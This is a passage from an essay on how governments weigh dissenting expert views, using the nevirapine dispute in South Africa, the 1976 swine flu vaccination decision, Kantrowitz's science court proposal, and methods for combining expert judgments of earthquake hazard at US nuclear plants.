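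The Treatment Action Campaign, which campaigned for access to AIDS drugs, and other organisations sued the government in August 2001. The High Court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably by refusing nevirapine to public patients whose doctors thought they needed it, and by failing to set a timetable for a national programme. On 5 July 2002 the Constitutional Court rejected the government's appeal. It ordered the government to make nevirapine available in hospitals and clinics and to extend testing and counselling, according to ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*. The court accepted that research could continue but not that it justified delaying a full programme, as the Dullah Omar Institute's *Minister of Health and others v Treatment Action Campaign and others* explains. Because the court was judging whether the policy was reasonable, it did not have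 to rule on the dissenters' scientific standing, unlike the trade tribunals that later had to do so for minority science on hormone-treated beef.

In 2003 the government adopted a plan to treat AIDS patients in the public health system, but the programme did not expand beyond pilot sites until 2004. By 2005 it was reaching 23% of the people who needed treatment, compared with 71% in Namibia and 85% in Botswana.

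### The estimate of 330,000 deaths

Chigwedere and colleagues compared the treatment South Africa provided with what they thought it could have provided as drug prices fell and foreign aid grew. For each year, they calculated

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (feasible coverage − actual coverage).

| Year | AIDS deaths | Actual coverage | Feasible coverage | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
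| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 patients. Treatment was assumed to give each of them an average of 6.7 more years, so the loss came to 2.2 million years of life. A similar calculation for nevirapine gave about 35,000 avoidable infections in babies and another 1.6 million years of life lost.

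The result depends heavily on the "feasible" column, which is a judgement. The estimate of lives lost is 226,800 if coverage could have reached only 40% by 2005, and 503,300 if it could have reached 70%. About 55% of the total comes from 2004 and 2005, when the government had officially accepted treatment but was slow to provide it.

Later research casts more doubt on the number of AIDS deaths. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, fitted a model to South Africa's death records and warned that models not fitted to such records may overstate deaths from HIV. They found that adult HIV deaths peaked at 231,000 in 2006. Using that peak for every year in the table would reduce the total to about 254,000, although the peak excludes children. They also found that most adults who died of HIV up to 2005 had never been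 diagnosed, so reaching 50% coverage would have required much more testing. This is a fair objection to the assumed coverage, but people also have less reason to get tested when no treatment is available.

A separate study by Nicoli Nattrass estimated 343,000 avoidable deaths. Geffen says in *Lost benefit of ARVs in South Africa* that the agreement increases confidence in both estimates, because neither team knew of the other's work. Geffen belonged to the Treatment Action Campaign, which had sued the government. The estimates also agree less closely than they appear to, because Nattrass's comparison ran to 2007. The exact number of avoidable deaths is uncertain, but a figure in the hundreds of thousands seems well supported.

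### Checks that were available in 2000

Mbeki could not judge the virology himself, but he could have asked what each side's trials showed. Treatment trials compare how patients fare with and without a drug, so they can show that it works regardless of what causes the disease. The trials in pregnant women were weaker evidence against the dissenters, because they measured HIV infection with tests the dissenters rejected. But nearly 60% of infected children at one Durban hospital died within two years, and even Turner, a dissenter, conceded that positive tests were associated with AIDS.

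The dissenters' predictions had also failed. Duesberg claimed that no health worker had caught AIDS from a patient, but Helene Gayle of the US Centers for Disease Control offered records of such cases to the panel. AIDS appeared before doctors prescribed AZT, which should not have happened if the drug caused the disease. Rasnick saw no evidence of an epidemic in South Africa, although Malegapuru Makgoba, head of the country's Medical Research Council, presented data showing a steep rise in deaths among young adults.

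Credentials were less useful, because Duesberg was an expert on retroviruses. It was more useful to ask who had worked on HIV itself. *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* states that Duesberg and several other prominent deniers had never done so. Clifford Lane, an American panel member whose team had seen the virus destroy CD4 cells in the laboratory, invited the government to send researchers to see the experiment.

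The two sides also responded differently to criticism. Duesberg had demanded that HIV meet Koch's postulates, the traditional rules for proving that a microbe causes a disease. According to *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, cases of infected laboratory workers and animal experiments appeared to meet them, but he did not change his mind. On the other side, Montagnier conceded that the standard test for the amount of virus in the blood was not very quantitative, and Morris responded with data showing that its results helped predict how patients would fare.

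### The argument from vindicated dissenters

People remember the dissenters who were right, as Barnard was about the Mississippi jetties, and forget most of the others. These successes are often used to defend listening to such minorities, but they don't show how often dissenters are right. If only one dissenting theory in fifty proved correct, there would still be many famous examples, and a new theory would still start with a 2% chance of being correct.

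The same checks separate Duesberg from dissenters who were later proved right. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, proposed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, which few specialists believed. If they were right, antibiotics would cure ulcers. Trials confirmed that they did, and most of the field had accepted the theory by the mid-1990s. Eads also made a prediction that soundings could check within thirty months. By 2000, Duesberg and his allies had been attacking the HIV explanation for more than a decade, and the evidence against them had grown stronger.

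Confirming a correct theory can take more than a decade, so a government may have reason to fund a dissenter's experiments. The South African panel's report listed ten research proposals, including several to check the reliability of HIV tests. Mbeki could have paid for those experiments and supplied nevirapine while he waited for the results.

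## The science court proposal, 1967-1977

The report of South Africa's AIDS panel set out both sides' advice without judging their arguments. More than thirty years earlier, in a 1967 article in *Science*, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" that would judge such arguments. Journalists later renamed it the science court. According to *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, by the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk, Kantrowitz complained that rival experts made contradictory technical claims that nobody challenged in public, which confused citizens and weakened the scientific basis of policy.

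### How the court would work

Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had published a similar idea in 1973, joined Kantrowitz on a task force that the Ford administration set up to develop the proposal. The two men drafted most of its report, which appeared in *Science* in August 1976. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that the most important addition to their earlier plans was a list of facts that both sides accepted. The procedure had five steps:

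1. Expert advocates for each side list the factual claims that they think matter to the policy.
2. A neutral referee passes each list to the other side, which accepts or challenges every claim. The accepted claims become a list of agreed facts.
3. At a public hearing, the advocates argue over the remaining claims and cross-examine each other. The referee keeps policy arguments out.
4. A panel of scientist-judges decides which claims the evidence supports and which it cannot settle.
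5. The judges publish their findings, which stand only until new evidence appears, and recommend no policy.

In Mazur's example, the judges could say how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but not whether the electricity was worth those cancers. The judges would be competent scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute, so they would be less likely to share an error with either side, though they would also know less about the subject than the people they were judging.

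Physics Today (1976) reported in May that the task force had not yet chosen an issue for a first trial or decided how much of the argument should be in writing. About 250 people attended a meeting on the proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the proposal's best-known critic, endorsed a trial by the end of the meeting. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. Jimmy Carter became president that month, his science advisers had other priorities, and the plans faded.

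### The swine flu decision of 1976

While the task force was at work, the same administration faced a decision that can be used to test the task force's idea. In February 1976 the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in samples from Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey. One soldier had died, and investigators eventually found thirteen sick men and signs of up to 500 infections. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. But by early March, nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else.

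*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next. On 10 March the CDC's committee of outside experts agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

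David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum recommending that the government buy the vaccine and give it to 213 million people within three months, at a cost of $134 million. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within two weeks. Sencer applied that deadline to the whole plan, although only the decision to make the vaccine was urgent. He polled the committee by telephone and reported that it was unanimous. One member later remembered hearing that Congress would approve only an all-out programme.

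The experts' doubts became fainter as the advice moved up the government.

| Source | Date | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Most committee members, privately | 10 March | 2% to 20% |
| Sencer's memorandum | 13 March | "Strong possibility" |
| Health secretary David Mathews, to the budget director | 15 March | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |
| Officials, to President Ford | 22 March | Possible, with unknown probability |

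Ford looked for dissent on 24 March. He asked a room of experts for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to speak privately. One expert later regretted keeping quiet. Alexander was not there because the White House aide who drew up the list had never heard of him, and the officials who knew of him did not suggest him.

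The aide had invited Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of rival polio vaccines, because he expected Salk to find any flaw in a plan that Sabin supported. This was sensible by Goldman's reasoning, since agreement means more from someone with a motive to disagree. But Salk also saw the programme as a great chance to protect people against more viruses. The show of hands was also weak because Ford asked about a single package, so nobody could vote to make the vaccine and wait.

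Vaccination began on 1 October, and officials suspended it on 16 December after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came. Researchers found that vaccinated people were about eleven times as likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The risk was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying was about 1 in 2 million. These rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people.

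The absence of a pandemic does not prove that Ford chose badly. Let p be the probability of a severe pandemic, D the deaths it would cause, and V the deaths from vaccinating everyone. Let f be the extra share of pandemic deaths that early vaccination would prevent, compared with keeping the vaccine in storage until an outbreak. Counting only deaths, early vaccination was better if

pDf > V.

Vaccinating 213 million people would have caused about 107 deaths. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some experts may have applied the same figure separately to a pandemic's arrival and to its severity. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of a severe pandemic was 0.04%. If such a pandemic killed a million people, early vaccination had to save at least an additional 27% of them, compared with a stockpile, to outweigh the deaths it caused. If both chances were 20%, it had to save only about an additional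 0.3%. A million deaths was probably too high, because antibiotics would have saved many patients, and nobody knew in March how many more people early vaccination would save than a stockpile. But the calculation shows that Ford needed to know how likely a severe pandemic was and how much protection the country would lose by waiting.

### Whether a hearing would have brought out stockpiling

The public debate on stockpiling came only in June, three months after Ford's announcement. Sabin had changed his mind and now wanted to store the vaccine and train volunteers to vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. Sencer replied that vaccinating the country would take two to three months, but a pandemic could spread in less than two months. Immunity would also take two weeks to develop. Most of the advisers sided with Sencer, partly because state officials said their plans were too far along to change.

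A science court could have tested Sencer's estimate. Neustadt and Fineberg found that his staff had assumed a six-day working week during an emergency and had not considered training reserve workers in advance, which an opposing advocate would probably have noticed. One state health commissioner later claimed that his state could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks. Immunity would have taken another two weeks to develop, for a total of eight, which would have been close to the speed of the pandemic.

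The actual campaign offers some support for Sencer. Health workers vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November, and at that rate it would have taken about 23 weeks to reach the 150 million whom CDC specialists considered realistic. But people had little reason to hurry when there was no swine flu, so this is weak evidence of how quickly they would have got vaccinated in an outbreak.

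The egg deadline left too little time for a hearing in March. The government could have ordered the vaccine and held the hearing that spring, but only by first separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. Neustadt and Fineberg think it should have separated them from the start. A science court could not have told Ford to do this, because it could not make policy recommendations. It could only have answered questions about speed and risk, and someone would have had to think of stockpiling to see why the speed mattered.

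A finding that the risk was unknown would not have helped either. In July, Ford asked whether anything had changed since March, and his chief health official, Theodore Cooper, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then, most specialists thought the odds were falling every week, but Ford could not see this from the word "unknown". If they had given him a figure of 10% in March, he would have seen it drop.

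Neustadt and Fineberg wanted experts to state probabilities or, if they refused, to say what evidence would make them change course. That last point was in effect Alexander's question, and answering it in March would probably have done more good than a court. A hearing would have had one advantage over the June meeting, because its judges would not have been the advisers who had already backed the programme.

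### Power lines in New York and Minnesota

Mazur tried the early steps of the procedure in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Two scientists, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, warned that the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous. They had testified at the same regulatory hearings as their opponents but had almost no direct contact with them in three years. Mazur asked Becker and Marino for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who complained that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino revised the list, and their opponents thought most of it much improved. The trial showed that the two sides could agree on what they were disputing, but Mazur stopped there, so it did not test the judges.

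Kantrowitz later ran a few hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on missile defence and the chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. These were closer to university seminars than to trials, and no government was waiting for the result. *The Proposed “Science Court”*, a law review article, defends Kantrowitz's model and illustrates it with an imagined case.

In Mazur's experience, the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one because a hearing could only put its position at risk. A government that relies on volunteers will therefore seldom get both sides to take part.

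In 1977 Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, offered a science court to farmers protesting against a high-voltage line across their land. The line already had official approval, so the farmers were losing, but they refused his terms. Perpich wanted the court to examine health and safety, but the farmers also wanted to contest whether the line was needed and whether it should cross farmland at all. The court never sat, and the power companies built the line.

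The farmers' refusal was reasonable. If the judges had found no danger to health, the farmers would have lost one argument in public without getting a hearing for the others. The governor could fairly have replied that everyone needed to know whether the line was dangerous, but a hearing on health alone would also have suggested to the public that the farmers had no other serious complaint.

### Facts, advocates and verdicts

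Kantrowitz's plan depends on separating facts from values. In *Contemplating a Science Court*, Garfield gives the example of President Reagan's missile defence programme: a court might judge whether the system was technically feasible and leave the politics and morality to others. But suppose the evidence showed the system would stop 90% of incoming missiles. Whether that counts as feasible depends on what the system is for, since the other 10% could still destroy several cities.

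Pamuk makes a more general version of this objection in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021). Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so an adviser who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Words such as "damage" and "risk" also mix description with evaluation. If scientists avoided them and described only the chemistry of a polluted lake, most readers would not know whether the water was safe.

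Mazur calls the objection a "red herring". In his trials, it was easy to ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made people ill without asking what the government should do for them. This shows that a court can word its questions neutrally, but its judges would still need a standard of proof. They could avoid most of that difficulty by giving a probability and letting the decision-maker decide what probability justifies action. The swine flu episode suggests that this would be hard to arrange, because Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give numbers.

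Another objection is that advocates trying to win may hide the weak points in their own case and exaggerate those in their opponents'. Mazur answers that experts in these disputes are already partisan, and that opposing positions are easier to compare when each side states its own as strongly as it can. The New York exchange gives him some support, since Becker and Marino improved their claims in response to criticism. But they were not facing a verdict, and people probably concede more readily when a concession can't lose them the case. The exchange was also in writing, which leaves less room for a polished performance than cross-examination does.

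Critics also feared that a "supreme court" of science would give uncertain findings too much authority. Kantrowitz's rule that findings stand only until new evidence appears partly addresses this concern, though a politician could easily quote the verdict and omit the rule. Mazur eventually decided that the court did not need judges, because in his trials nobody could settle the remaining disputes with the existing data. He thought it would be enough to have a referee help the two sides list their points of agreement and disagreement. Analysts of earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants later combined rival estimates instead of choosing one.

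Dropping the judges would be a mistake in some disputes. Judges from neighbouring fields could have told Mbeki that the evidence on HIV clearly favoured one side. Mazur's conclusion fits disputes where the crucial data are missing, and his few trials may have included only disputes of that kind.

### Pamuk's citizen jury

Pamuk wants to revive the court with a jury of randomly chosen citizens in place of the scientist-judges. Experts would still argue and cross-examine each other in public, but over a policy question, such as whether to close schools during a pandemic. The jury would weigh the experts' claims against its own values and recommend what to do. She mentions artificial intelligence as a source of future dilemmas, but most of her examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic.

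This design deals with the problem of separating facts from values by giving both to people entitled to judge values. It would have suited the Minnesota farmers better, because a jury could have considered whether the power line was needed. In 1976 a jury could have recommended making the vaccine and waiting to use it, which Kantrowitz's judges could not.

The drawback is that laypeople would have to judge the science. Pamuk expects cross-examination to expose hidden assumptions and show how uncertain each side is, but Goldman's doubts about novices apply to jurors as much as to presidents. Adding jurors would not help much, because the same good speaker could mislead all of them. The risk seems acceptable for a choice like the one over swine flu, which depended heavily on how much danger and expense the public would accept. The risk is much greater in a dispute like the one over HIV, because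 a jury that got the virology wrong could recommend withholding a drug that worked.

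## Earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants

The experts who studied earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants in the 1980s gave probabilities, unlike the health officials who would not tell President Ford in 1976 how likely a swine flu pandemic was. But one of the experts sometimes gave figures far higher than everyone else's. Two large studies handled such disagreements differently and reached different results, which left the government unsure how far a single outlier should move an estimate.

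### What a hazard curve shows

A seismic hazard curve gives the yearly chance that the ground at a site will shake harder than any given level. Engineers often measure the shaking as acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g). To draw the curve, analysts divide the surrounding region into earthquake sources, such as faults, and estimate how often each one produces an earthquake large enough to matter. A ground-motion model then predicts how hard an earthquake of a given size and distance would shake the site. For a level of shaking a, the yearly rate is

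λ(a) = Σ νᵢ × P(shaking exceeds a, given an earthquake in source i),

where νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes in source i. Suppose the only source produces one earthquake every 20 years, and 1 in 500 of them would shake the site harder than 0.3g. The rate is then 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000 a year. Over 40 years of operation, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.004), or about 0.4%. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives the rest of the curve.

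Small disagreements about ground motion can greatly change these probabilities. Earthquakes of the same size and distance don't all shake a site equally hard, and analysts usually assume that the natural logarithm of the shaking follows a normal distribution. Suppose a plant can withstand shaking three standard deviations above one expert's prediction. About 1 such earthquake in 740 would shake it harder than that. If another expert predicts shaking one standard deviation stronger, the figure becomes 1 in 44, or 17 times as high. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the second prediction is only 1.8 times the first.

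Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so experts there have little data and can reasonably disagree about the sources of earthquakes and the ground motion they would cause. Each set of assumptions produces its own hazard curve. Analysts therefore report a family of curves, including the mean, the median and upper fractiles such as the 85th. They are 85% confident that the true curve lies below the 85th fractile.

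### Livermore, EPRI and Expert 5

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes the two studies, both published in 1989. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, produced curves for the 69 sites east of the Rocky Mountains that then had operating nuclear plants. It questioned many experts individually and combined their answers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity companies' research body, covered most of the same sites. It put its earthquake-source experts into teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

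At most sites the two mean curves differed significantly, and Livermore's was generally higher, but the medians were much closer. A few very high estimates would produce this pattern by pulling up one of the means.

Some high estimates came from the ground-motion specialist known as Expert 5. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, Livermore had recognised in 1987 that this expert's input could dominate the upper fractiles of its results, especially at sites on rock. The mean is more sensitive to the upper fractiles than to any other part of the distribution. Two other specialists, McCann and McGuire, questioned how Expert 5 had used ground-motion data from the western United States to build a model for the East.

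The same document warns that EPRI may have made the opposite error by underestimating the uncertainty about ground motion, which reduced confidence in its curves below about the 15th percentile and above about the 85th. EPRI's analysts had selected the models themselves, so an outlier like Expert 5 had less opportunity to affect the result. This protected the mean from a bad model, but it would also have excluded a good model that the analysts disliked.

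Livermore later questioned its experts again to improve their estimates of uncertainty, and Sobel (1994) published the new figures in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*. Asking again was sensible, because an expert who gives an extreme number may have misunderstood the question. But experts who know that their first answers caused trouble may also move towards their colleagues for that reason alone.

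### Three averages of the same five estimates

Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a damaging shock at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The table shows three averages of their estimates, and what happens to each if the fifth expert gives a different figure.

| Chance per 100,000 a year | Fifth expert: 1 in 1,000 | Fifth expert: 1 in 100 | Fifth expert: 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
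| Arithmetic mean | 21 | 201 | 0.8 |
| Geometric mean | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Taking the arithmetic mean amounts to giving each of the five estimates a one-fifth chance of being the correct one. The dissenter's estimate accounts for 96% of the resulting mean of 21 in 100,000. A dissenter whose estimate was a hundred times lower than the others would have little effect, so the arithmetic mean is much more sensitive to alarming dissent than to reassuring dissent.

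The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the estimates. It is suitable when the experts are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The dissenter then counts as one noisy measurement among five, so a hundredfold disagreement moves the result by a factor of 100^(1/5), or about 2.5.

The median does not depend on how far the dissenter's estimate is above the middle. This works well if extreme estimates are usually mistakes, but badly if the dissenter has found a real fault under the plant. Researchers face the same choice of average when they summarise surveys of AI experts about the chance of a catastrophe.

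The choice of average can determine whether a plant is worth strengthening. Suppose the work costs $20 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss if the earthquake struck in the next 40 years. The expected loss without the work is about $83 million using the arithmetic mean, $10 million using the geometric mean and $4 million using the median, so the work is worth its cost only under the arithmetic mean.

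For a decision like this one, the arithmetic mean has the strongest claim, because averaging the possible losses requires averaging the probabilities in the same way. But nothing requires the weights to be equal. If w is the chance that the dissenter is right and the other four are right otherwise, the yearly chance of the shock is

(1 − w)/100,000 + w/1,000.

The work pays for itself when this exceeds 5 in 100,000, which happens when w is above about 4%. The decision therefore depends on whether the dissenter has at least about a 4% chance of being right. Judging that requires considering the experts' reasons, which none of the three averages reflects.

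Budnitz and colleagues accept that decision theory uses the mean, but they warn against giving a decision-maker only the mean, because a very unlikely high value can dominate it. A manager who saw only "21 in 100,000" would not know that no expert on the panel believed that figure, or that more research on one disputed model might change it more than anything else would.

### The seismic committee's procedure

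The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Its seven members, chaired by Robert Budnitz, spent four years on a procedure for future studies. They concluded that hazard studies differ mainly because of procedure, not technical matters. They did not try to find out which of the two 1989 studies was right, so their conclusion is more a judgement from experience than a diagnosis of those studies.

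The committee thought that earlier studies had confused several jobs. A proponent argues for one model. An evaluator weighs all the models, including other people's, and a resource expert explains a particular set of data, such as a map of nearby faults. The integrator combines everything into a single distribution and takes responsibility for it. The integrator also has to judge the competing arguments, which was not required for the South African AIDS panel's report.

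The integrator's distribution should cover "the center, the body, and the range of technical interpretations" that the wider technical community would hold if it had studied the same evidence. It should therefore include minority views that the evidence can support, weighted by their credibility. The committee did not expect scientists to agree on a single model.

The amount of work depends on how important, complex and disputed the question is.

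| Level | What happens | Who evaluates the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reviews the literature | Integrator |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts | Integrator |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate | Integrator |
| 4 | The integrator runs a panel of evaluators | Panel, then integrator |

A single project can use different levels for different issues. The committee gives the example of a large bridge in Illinois, where engineers might hold a Level 3 debate on the evidence for prehistoric earthquakes and use a Level 1 review for everything else. A study for the most important facilities could cost more than a million dollars.

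Level 4 has seven steps:

1. The integrator identifies the technical questions that affect the result enough to need a panel.
2. The integrator takes nominations and selects a varied group of experts who are willing to judge models other than their own.
3. The experts meet to refine the questions, and all of them receive the same data.
4. Specialists train them to state their uncertainty as probabilities and warn them about overconfidence.
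5. Proponents defend their models in front of the panel, and the integrator interviews each evaluator individually.
6. The integrator shows the panel how its answers affect the hazard curve, allows members to change them, and combines the results.
7. The integrator and the experts document their reasoning.

In the interviews, the evaluators first give their own estimates and then estimate what the whole informed community would say. The questions resemble those of Prelec and colleagues, but the committee uses the answers to check whether the panel is typical of the field.

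The committee tried parts of this procedure in two workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussions, the experts disagreed about which single model they would use. But when they had to divide their confidence among all the models, their weights were very similar. Much of the apparent disagreement had come from making each expert choose one model. The agreement is weaker evidence that the weights were correct, because the experts had already listened to one another at length.

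The committee expected equal weights to suit most panels that had worked together in this way, but not panels with an outlier. It defined an outlier as an expert whose view is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. In one earlier study, an expert was certain of earthquakes at the top of the Mercalli intensity scale throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of 1/5. If only one specialist in a hundred shared it, the committee thought a weight of 1/100 might be fairer. In the five-estimate example, that change would reduce the mean from 21 to about 2 in 100,000, and strengthening the plant would no longer be worth the cost.

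Peer reviewers check both the science and how the integrator has run the study. The committee preferred that they take part throughout, because a mistake found in the final draft may force the team to redo months of work. It acknowledged that reviewers who stay with a project for years may lose some of their independence. Continuous review matters more when no panel of evaluators exists to challenge the integrator, and in that case the committee strongly recommended it for both the science and the process. Reviewers can also include minority views in their own reports, so a reviewer can record disagreement with the others about whether the team treated dissent properly.

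### Objections and later revisions

Giving a weight of 1/100 to a view that one scientist in a hundred holds means weighting views by their support in the whole field. This corrects for a panel that overrepresents dissenters, as Mbeki's did, and it would have served South Africa well. But any error that the field shares will also appear in the result. In the early 1980s, an integrator who followed this rule would have given very little weight to the theory that bacteria cause ulcers.

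The committee partly protects dissenters by requiring the integrator to hear an outlier's arguments before reducing that expert's weight. But the integrator and the other panel members, whom the outlier is contradicting, then judge whether those arguments are sound. The committee also reproduces, as a model, guidelines for a study at Yucca Mountain that allow the removal of a panel member who supports one theory to the exclusion of all others. This rule is reasonable for an expert who ignores data, but it could also remove one who has good evidence that every other model is wrong. That expert could still appear as a proponent, but would lose any direct say in the weights.

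Nobody can check an estimate of what an imaginary, fully informed community would believe, either. Later guidance changed the target to the range of technically defensible interpretations, whoever holds them. This is an improvement because it directs attention to the evidence for a view instead of the number of its supporters, although someone still has to decide which interpretations are defensible.

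An outside panel from the National Research Council reviewed the original procedure. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) then drew on experience from actual studies, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues) updated the guidance again. Kevin Coppersmith, a member of the original committee, co-wrote both reports, and David Boore, another member, co-wrote the 2009 report. Their experience was useful, but they were partly reviewing their own design, as were two of the Panama Canal reviewers in 1909.

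American plants relied on Level 3 studies when they reassessed their earthquake hazard after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The expensive Level 4 panel has not become the standard.

Meanwhile, estimates of the hazard had risen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 199* describes the reference value that the agency used for new plants, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that shaking would exceed the design level. This was the median for 29 sites in the central and eastern United States. In 2004, preliminary results from the US Geological Survey suggested a figure of about 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because scientists had developed new ground-motion models. Power Magazine reported that a later model of earthquake sources was also expected to raise the estimated chance of a given level of shaking.

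Using the median limited the influence of a single extreme expert, but it could not correct for a field whose central estimate was several times too low. This suggests that the range of respectable opinion in the 1980s was a poor guide to how far the estimates might move. The later rise in the majority's estimates does not show that Expert 5's model was well built, and nobody has shown that the new models resemble it.

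### Cooke's test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how accurately they answer questions, regardless of whether others in their field agree with them. His method is known as the Classical Model, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. The experts answer the question of interest and also "seed" questions from their own field, whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values, which they believe the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

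If those probabilities are sound, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low values, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high values. Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ the shares that actually occur over N questions. The distance between them is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND.

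Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. The first expert gets 2, 8, 8 and 2, and scores about 0.62. The second gets 5, 5, 5 and 5, and scores about 0.00014. The second expert is overconfident, since half of the true answers fall outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

An expert could be accurate but useless by always giving enormous ranges, so there is also an information score. For each question, the analysts take a range wide enough to cover all the experts' answers, spread probability evenly over it, and let uᵢ be the share that falls in the expert's interval i. The information score is the average over the questions of

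Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/uᵢ),

which is larger when the expert's intervals are narrow. For quantities that span many orders of magnitude, the analysts spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by information, and it is zero if accuracy is below a cutoff. The analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score. Accuracy scores can differ by factors of thousands and information scores usually differ much less, so an expert can seldom make up for poor accuracy by sounding precise.

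This method can produce a very different result from the seismic committee's procedure. Suppose the lone expert in the earlier example scored 0.62 for accuracy and the other four scored 0.00014 each, with equal information scores. The lone expert would receive 99.9% of the weight, and the weighted mean would be almost 1 in 1,000. If the scores were reversed, it would be almost exactly 1 in 100,000. But the method does not correct for shared error, so four experts who use the same model and score equally well still receive four shares of the weight.

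There is strong evidence that many experts do badly on seed questions. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. It is harder to show that Cooke's weights solve the problem. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the same 33 studies. But the comparison used the same questions that had determined the weights, which gave the performance weights a large advantage.

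A fairer test would use the quantities that the experts were originally asked to estimate, but their true values seldom become known. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The decision analyst Robert Clemen published the most thorough criticism of the method in 2008, but his sample of studies was too small to settle the matter. Eggstaff and colleagues applied cross-validation to a much larger set in 2014. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* presents the results for 62 studies as clearly favouring performance weights.

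Cross-validation is difficult because most studies have few seed questions to divide. A later set of 49 studies had 580, or about 12 each. If the overconfident expert had answered only 8 questions, with counts of 2, 2, 2 and 2, the accuracy score would have been about 0.04 instead of 0.00014. Weights based on half the questions are therefore much rougher than those a real study would use, so cross-validation probably understates the method's advantage. But Cooke and his collaborators have done much of the validation work, and ideally the testers would have no stake in the method.

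Performance weights probably do somewhat better than equal weights when good seed questions exist, though they may not in any particular study. A government could use the seed questions to test both combinations before adopting either, then choose whichever does better. An agency that commits to equal weights in advance usually doesn't learn how good its experts' judgments are.

Good questions for testing experts are especially hard to find for earthquakes. Analysts can ask experts to predict recordings from recent moderate earthquakes, but nuclear engineers also need to know about shaking that a site might experience once in 100,000 years. An expert who does well on moderate earthquakes may still be wrong about extreme ones. Even so, testing Expert 5's model on new recordings from the East would have given better evidence of its accuracy than its distance from the other experts' models did.

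## Flight decisions at NASA over recorded dissent

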